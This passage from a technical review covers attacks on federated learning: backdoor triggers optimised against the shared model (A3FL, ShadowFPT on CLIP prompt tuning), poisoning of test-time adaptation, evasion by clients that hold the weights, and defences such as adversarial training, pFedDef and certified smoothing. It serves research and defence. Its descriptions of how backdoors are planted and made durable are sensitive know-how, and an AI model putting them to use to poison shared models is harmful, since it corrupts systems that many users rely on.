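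Zizzo and colleagues then gave the attacker exact knowledge of the images that the server checks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could not produce a working model that passed the check. On MNIST, it succeeded for small sets of images but had found no solution for 500 images after 72 hours of computing. The more images the attacker had to match, the more robust its model actually became, which defeated the purpose of the attack.

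#### How often could the attacker do this?

Of the federation's 500 clients, 175 (35%) were malicious. In each round, the server selected five clients and took the median of each weight, which protects the model as long as no more than two of the five are malicious. The attacker therefore waited for a round near the end of training in which the server had selected at least three malicious clients.

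With 35% of clients malicious, this happens in about 23% of rounds. If only five of the 500 clients were malicious, the chance would be

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{495}{2} + \binom{5}{4}\binom{495}{1} + \binom{5}{5}}{\binom{500}{5}} \approx 0.0000048$$

or about once in 200,000 rounds. The attack is realistic against this server only if the attacker controls a large share of the federation. Plain averaging would be another matter, because a single client could use model replacement.

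### Triggers computed on the shared model

An attacker can also use its copy of the model to design a better backdoor. Most of the triggers described so far are patterns the attacker chose in advance. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses PGD to optimise the trigger against the current shared model. It adjusts a small square until adding it to any image pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen class, whereas evasion alters a single image until the model misclassifies it. The malicious client then trains on images with this square, so the model also adapts to the trigger.

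In this method, the attacker also prepares for later training by simulating a model that has learned to ignore the trigger, then looking for a trigger that works on both that model and the current one.

In A3FL's main experiments, the server selected ten of 100 clients in each round to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients attacked only between rounds 1,900 and 2,000. With one malicious client and norm clipping as the defence, A3FL succeeded 99.75% of the time, while the best of four rival backdoors succeeded 13.9% of the time. A3FL reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 0.28 percentage points across the defences tested.

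With five malicious clients and norm clipping, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time 1,000 rounds after the attack ended, while all the competing backdoors had quickly fallen below 50%. Such a backdoor could survive until the model is released without the careful timing that short-lived backdoors need.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight given to the simulated future model from 0 to 1, and success under norm clipping changed by at most half a percentage point. Most of the immediate effect therefore seems to come from fitting the trigger to the current model, which is close to ordinary evasion. This may explain why so little poisoning was enough. If the square already fools an unpoisoned model on many images, the malicious client only has to strengthen that weakness, and a small update may be enough. Testing the optimised square on an unpoisoned model would show how much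 the poisoning adds.

The federation was also small, so a lone malicious client would take part in about ten of the 100 attack rounds, whereas one phone among a million would probably not take part in any.

Researchers disagree about whether such triggers can be expected to last. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that both fixed patterns and adversarial perturbations tie the backdoor closely to the model's main task, so honest updates dilute it. Its own method optimises the trigger so that the model treats poisoned and ordinary examples as differently as possible. A3FL's results, however, suggest that dilution can at least be very slow when the trigger is fitted to the shared model.

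*ShadowFPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to federated prompt tuning. The clients leave CLIP, a large pretrained model, unchanged and train only a small set of prompt parameters. Because CLIP doesn't change, the attacker can use public images to compute a trigger on it before federated training begins, and later adapt the trigger to the current shared prompt. An outsider could also compute the initial trigger, but only a member of the federation can poison the prompt.

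### Poisoning models that adapt during use

Evasion and poisoning are harder to tell apart if a model keeps learning from the inputs it classifies. In test-time adaptation, a client adjusts its model to new conditions without labels. For example, a van might adapt its sign classifier to fog by making the model more confident about the signs it encounters. In the federated version, clients also send these adjustments to the server, which averages them.

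A malicious client can train its own model on altered images and send the resulting update to the server. This is data poisoning, although the altered images resemble adversarial examples and the attacker computes them in much the same way. The attacker controls its own inputs, so it doesn't need to get altered images into anyone else's. When the server averages the update into the shared model, the damage spreads to inputs the attacker never touches.

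*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten clients, five of them malicious. Half of the images each malicious client processed were altered. The test images, from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, were photographs with heavy noise, blur and other distortions. The table gives the honest clients' accuracy with two adaptation methods, Tent and CoTTA.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
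|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.51% | 56.66% | 54.28% | 53.24% |
| Tent, each client alone | 81.08% | 80.97% | 68.59% | 67.18% |
| Tent with FedAvg | 81.19% | 77.95% | 68.13% | 55.15% |
| CoTTA with FedAvg | 81.61% | 74.82% | 65.94% | 50.67% |

Under attack, honest clients using Tent lost little accuracy when they adapted alone, but they lost 13 points on CIFAR-100-C when they shared their updates. Sharing did not improve their accuracy on that dataset even without an attack, so they would have done better to adapt alone.

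The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where a model under attack still did much better than one that didn't adapt. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed nearly all the benefit of Tent and left CoTTA worse than no adaptation.

The paper describes its attacker as a single client, but half the clients in these experiments were malicious. The researchers also varied the number of malicious clients and found that accuracy fell as that number rose. They report that even one malicious client caused a noticeable drop.

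The attacker in these tests could read the shared model but had to estimate the model that the next round of averaging would produce. An attacker with full knowledge of that next model reduced honest clients' accuracy by only about half a percentage point more on each dataset. In this attack, being able to send updates matters far more than knowing exactly which model the victims will run next.

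## Which defences reduce the advantage of a client that can read the model?

Defences against poisoning do not stop evasion. Krum, trimmed mean and norm clipping all act on the updates that clients send, and a client that only wants to evade the finished model can send honest ones. Li and colleagues note that rules such as Krum cannot exclude attackers who behave well throughout training. Rejecting the attacker's update would not help either, because the server would still send that client the new model in the next round unless it expelled the client.

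Robust aggregation can help indirectly by protecting the training that makes a model resist evasion. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 51 clients that trained on adversarial versions of handwritten digits. The table shows the share of attacked digits that the model classified correctly. The Bulyan rule applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean.

| Server's method | No malicious clients | With malicious clients | Number malicious |
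|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.92% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 92.82% | 46.20% | 24 |
| Bulyan | 92.71% | 79.01% | 12 |
| Krum | 81.82% | 0.29% | 24 |

With Krum, the model seemed robust because its accuracy under the standard PGD attack was 81.99%. But the malicious clients had only made the gradients vanish, and an attack that accounted for this reduced accuracy to 0.29%. These clients made up almost half of the federation, a share few real attackers would control, but Krum made the model less robust even when every client was honest.

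### Federated adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses evasion directly. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the average loss over the examples. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to find an approximate solution. In the federated version, each client runs PGD on its own data and its own copy of the model, trains on the altered examples with their correct labels, and returns its weights as usual.

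Zizzo and colleagues used adversarial training in federated learning, and believed they were the first to do so. They made half of each training batch adversarial. In an idealised federation, where 51 clients had equal shares of CIFAR-10 and all took part in every round, the model correctly classified 70.29% of unaltered images and 35.59% of images attacked with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The same training on pooled data gave 75.20% and 38.58%, so federation lowered accuracy by about five points on unaltered images and three on attacked ones.

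Adversarial training was harder in a more realistic test, which used handwritten characters from 3,500 people and three clients in each round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial, but it converged when clients started with 10% adversarial examples and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. This schedule raised accuracy on adversarial examples from zero to 33.69%, while clean accuracy was 72.28%, compared with 82.61% for an undefended model. The researchers found the schedule by trial and error, which isn't always possible in a real federation because no one holds all the data.

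They also found that a longer attack, with 100 steps and 40 restarts, lowered the adversarial accuracy of all their models on this dataset by 10–20%, but they could not explain why the drop was so large. A client that has the weights has time to run such an attack.

### Why is it hard for clients?

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the training step itself. Training on an adversarial example made with ten PGD steps therefore takes 11 pairs of passes instead of one. If half the examples are adversarial, training takes about six times as much computation, or about 21 times as much with 40 steps.

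*SAFE* (2026), which concerns brain-computer interfaces, uses the single-step FGSM to limit computation on weak devices. FGSM needs only two passes for each adversarial example, but the model trains on a weaker attack than it may face. Kim and colleagues note that multi-step attacks may fool adversarially trained models.

The examples also go out of date. An image altered to fool the model in round 10 may no longer be the worst case in round 500, so the client would ideally alter it again. A hospital can do this in every round, but a phone will probably take part in training at most once.

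Memory is another obstacle, because a network needs extra capacity to be both accurate and robust. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a small network with one that needed five times as much memory. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the large network had higher clean accuracy (79.74% against 66.57%) and, by a smaller margin, higher adversarial accuracy (56.76% against 54.33%). A device without enough memory can move parts of a large network to and from storage, but training with PGD requires many more of these transfers than ordinary training.

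Uneven data across clients can do more damage than anything described above. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) tested clients that each held images from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 66.23% to 26.67%, and adversarial accuracy from 51.51% to about 25%. When clients shared data at a setting of 40%, the scores rose to 70.09% and 54.79%. The abstract names an attack, FGSM, only for the centralised model, so the federated adversarial scores may be higher than PGD would give.

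Sharing data also gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. It helps an attacker too, because a malicious client that receives other clients' images can train a better surrogate.

### How much does it help against an insider?

Kim and colleagues trained models with ten steps of PGD and then attacked them with the same settings as before, including the $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5. On CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 0.80. Adversarial accuracy was 0.77 against an outsider's attack and 0.30 against a client's.

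Without the defence, the model scored 0.93 on clean images, 0.02 against an outsider and 0.00 against a client. Adversarial training made the model harder for both to fool, but it helped far more against outsiders, so the advantage of knowing the weights grew from 2 percentage points to 47.

The outsider's score may make the defence look more effective than it is. Kim and colleagues describe the outsider's surrogate as a separate FedAvg model and do not mention adversarial training. An outsider who guessed that the victim's model was adversarially trained could train the surrogate the same way, which would probably make the two models more alike.

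Adversarial training can help a client that uses no gradients. It raised the model's error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 7% to 20%, so a client that privately tests such images on its own copy would need about five attempts on average to find a mistake, instead of 14.

### pFedDef

Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM, which gives each client its own mixture of three shared models. An attacking client must then fool a model that differs from its own and has been trained to resist adversarial examples.

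Clients create adversarial examples with their current personalised models and refresh them every few rounds. Each aims for the same proportion of adversarial examples, but some devices can't reach it. Clients with spare capacity then produce more than their share, and the method favours those whose data resemble the weaker clients' data. This increased robustness most when few devices had spare capacity, and left clean accuracy about the same.

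The table compares pFedDef with federated adversarial training and with clients that did adversarial training alone.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack by a client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Federated adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
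| CelebA | Adversarial training alone | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Federated adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Adversarial training alone | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Federated adversarial training | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training alone | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
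| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The paper's abstract reports a 60% gain in robustness against insiders. On CIFAR-10, this is the rise from 0.30 to 0.48, or 18 percentage points, while clean accuracy falls by 14 points. Clean accuracy is 27 points lower than that of an undefended FedAvg model.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often insiders attack. If a share $q$ of all CIFAR-10 inputs are adversarial examples from other clients, the three models classify these fractions of all inputs correctly:

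- Undefended FedAvg: $0.93 - 0.93q$
- Federated adversarial training: $0.80 - 0.50q$
- pFedDef: $0.66 - 0.18q$

The undefended model is the most accurate when fewer than about 30% of inputs are adversarial, and pFedDef is the most accurate only when more than about 44% are. Hardly any application faces attacks on that scale. On this dataset, the defence makes sense only if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it would for a lock that uses face recognition.

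pFedDef did much better on CelebA, where it nearly doubled robustness against insiders without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robustness rose from 0.07 to 0.16 and clean accuracy fell by only two points, but the attack still made more than half of the model's correct answers wrong.

pFedDef also takes away an attacker's ability to check the result in advance, because success on the attacker's model doesn't guarantee success on the victim's.

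The defence requires more computation and communication from clients than adversarial training alone, since they train three component models and exchange all of them with the server. Kim and colleagues describe FedEM as resource-intensive, but they found little benefit from making more than 30% of examples adversarial or using more than five PGD steps. They also warn that pFedDef may not work with existing robust aggregation rules, which would leave it vulnerable to clients that send greatly enlarged updates.

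Local tuning is a simpler alternative. When clients trained the hardened FedAvg model further on their own data, it became about as robust to attacks from other clients as pFedDef. But Kim and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who keeps an untuned copy.

#### Did anyone adapt the attack to pFedDef?

Kim and colleagues tested stronger attacks. More PGD steps reduced pFedDef's accuracy less than that of FedAvg, FedEM or ordinary federated adversarial training. Three colluding clients who averaged their changes to an image gained little against pFedDef, though the same method had worked against FedEM. Kim and colleagues conclude that pFedDef would withstand attackers who try various mixtures of the component models.

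Neither attack was designed for pFedDef, however. As with FedEM, a malicious client lacks only the victim's mixing weights $\pi_m$, so it could look for one change that works across many mixtures of the component models $h_m$:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[L\Big(\sum_m \pi_m h_m(x+\delta),\, y\Big)\Big]$$

This differs from averaging three finished changes, which may partly cancel one another. Kim and colleagues explain pFedDef's success by showing that adversarial training pushes clients' models apart. The average inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction rose from 4.48 with FedEM to 32.7 with pFedDef. But they measured the distance in directions computed for a single client's model, so the models may still share a weakness in other directions.

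An attack that used the victim's exact mixing weights would show the worst case. Without that result or an attack on many mixtures, 0.48 is only the score against a client that attacks its own mixture and relies on the attack transferring to the victim's.

### Filtering the input

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* combines adversarial training with a filter at the model's input. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image, treated as a matrix of pixel values, as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Training learns a mask that changes the weights:

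$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i m_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $u_i v_i^T$ is a pattern, $\sigma_i$ is its strength in the image, and $m_i$ is the mask's value for it. A small $m_i$ suppresses the pattern. The mask is meant to weaken the patterns that adversarial changes exploit and keep the ones that identify the object.

The paper tested the defence on FedProx with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and four transfer attacks of 100 steps each. The table gives each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

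| Dataset and clients' data | Network | Adversarial training alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alike | VGG11 | 93.53% / 78.01% | 92.62% / 79.87% |
| CIFAR-10, alike | WRN28 | 85.97% / 78.22% | 86.40% / 82.50% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | VGG11 | 86.14% / 45.14% | 83.56% / 49.89% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | WRN28 | 74.50% / 45.68% | 77.49% / 54.11% |
| SVHN, alike | VGG11 | 95.69% / 42.93% | 95.67% / 45.55% |
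| SVHN, alike | WRN28 | 95.69% / 54.90% | 95.50% / 56.48% |
| SVHN, uneven | VGG11 | 93.56% / 27.38% | 94.05% / 28.48% |
| SVHN, uneven | WRN28 | 90.75% / 23.22% | 92.00% / 24.99% |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, since undefended models scored below 1%. The filter added 1.1 to 9.3 points, depending on the attack, usually with little effect on clean accuracy.

The paper's theory does not explain the improvement. According to the theory, the mask should reduce the largest gradient in the bound on the difference between the attacker's and victim's losses. But a smaller bound keeps the two losses closer together, which the paper defines as better transfer.

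The attacks may also have been too weak to test the defence properly. A centralised VGG11 model, included for comparison, classified 95.68% of clean images correctly and at least 93.43% under attack. In Li and colleagues' white-box tests with the same budget, a centralised ResNet50 with adversarial training classified only 46.09% correctly. The networks differ, but the large gap suggests that the attacker's surrogate was a poor match for the defended model.

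The paper reports no white-box attacks and no attacks designed to get past the filter. An attacker could include the decomposition in its PGD calculation, or put its changes into the patterns that the mask keeps. Dang and colleagues report that stronger or adaptive attacks defeated similar defences based on randomisation, detection and filtering, and that only adversarial training remained effective.

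The paper calls its defence efficient but reports no measurements of time or memory. Clients still have to create adversarial examples, and they also have to decompose every image during training and whenever they use the model.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence proves that no change to the input within a given budget can alter the model's answer. The proof covers every attack within that budget, including ones nobody has invented, even if the attacker knows all the weights, so a client gains no advantage there from reading the model.

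Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. The model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

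can alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of them stay where they were.

For pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$ give a guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.58. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. To cover all of these at the same $p$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75. Few networks could recognise a small photograph under that much noise 99% of the time.

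Estimating $p$ also requires sampling. Showing with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99 takes about 690 noisy copies of the input, all classified the same way. That could be acceptable for a hospital scan, but it's a lot for a phone filtering every message. Adding noise during training takes little compute by comparison, because it needs no PGD.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chen, Kailkhura and others that adds randomised smoothing to federated adversarial training. The proofs in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* covered changes of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, an eighth of the budget in most of the experiments described here.

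Adversarial training and certificates cover only small changes to an existing input, so neither guarantees any protection against a spammer who writes a message from scratch.

### How robust are the best federated models?

White-box tests are the fairest measure for FedAvg. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tang et al. use "joint" to mean that every client trains the whole network.

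| Work | Network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ResNet50 | PGD, 10 steps | 81.05% | 39.11% |
| Tang and colleagues, joint | VGG16 | PGD, 20 steps | 79.74% | 56.76% |
| Tang and colleagues, FedProphet | VGG16 | PGD, 20 steps | 77.79% | 59.22% |

Tang and colleagues' models did much better than Li and colleagues', despite uneven client data and a longer attack. The two studies used different training methods and networks, so it is hard to say why. AutoAttack reduced the joint model's score only slightly further, to 55.01%, which makes it less likely that the model only looked robust because PGD had stalled.

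FedProphet is designed for devices that can't hold the whole network. It divides the network into seven modules, and clients train them one after another, adding adversarial changes to each module's input. This reduces the memory a client needs for VGG16 from 302 MB to about 60 MB. More powerful devices train several modules at once. In a simulation with a balanced mix of devices, training took about 26 hours and was 2.4 times as fast as joint training.

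The method worked less well on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes. When most devices were weak, its adversarial accuracy was 14.93%, compared with 19.76% for joint training.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reduces memory use and upload time in another way. Clients start from a large pretrained image model and train only small added matrices and a classifier. They share the matrices but not their classifiers, so a malicious client doesn't have the victim's full model. With a medium-sized model, the method reduced memory use from 4.86 GB to 2.73 GB. On a computer used in self-driving vehicles, uploading an update took 0.7 seconds instead of 13.8.

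Training was still slow. One pass over the data took about 800 seconds on that computer, so the experiments' five passes in each of 50 rounds would take about 56 hours.

On CIFAR-10, Lorica's accuracy was 60.83% on clean images and 57.52% under white-box PGD. Standard federated adversarial training with TRADES scored 50.12% and 43.39%. These tests probably overstate how robust the models are. FGSM reduced Lorica's accuracy to 54.26%, further than PGD did, although PGD is the multi-step version of FGSM and should be stronger. Some comparison models also did better under attack than on clean images. A good attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

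Qi and colleagues also found that when clients trained with 15 PGD steps instead of three, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.66% to 59.12%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.54% to 57.37%.

### What does hiding the model add?

If locked apps or secure hardware kept the weights from clients, a malicious client would have to attack like an outsider. Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much that would help. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's accuracy was when the attacker was an outsider instead of a client.

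| Dataset | Undefended FedAvg | Federated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 47 |
| CelebA | 13 | 51 |
| Fake News | 25 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 24 |

Hiding the weights of an undefended model might achieve very little, because adversarial examples made on a good surrogate fool the model almost as often as examples made on the real weights. Hiding could achieve much more if the model has had adversarial training. The two measures work best together, since adversarial training weakens attacks made through a surrogate and hiding the weights forces the attacker to use one.

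Hiding the weights will probably protect less in practice than these figures suggest, because a client can still train a surrogate on its own data. Li and colleagues found this much more effective when the client held a large share of the total data, so hiding the weights should protect a large federation of phones better than a small group of hospitals. A malicious client could also adversarially train its surrogate, but neither study reports how well that works against a hardened model.

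Combining the measures is also demanding for a phone, which would have to run PGD inside the protected part of its memory, where even ordinary training may be hard to fit.
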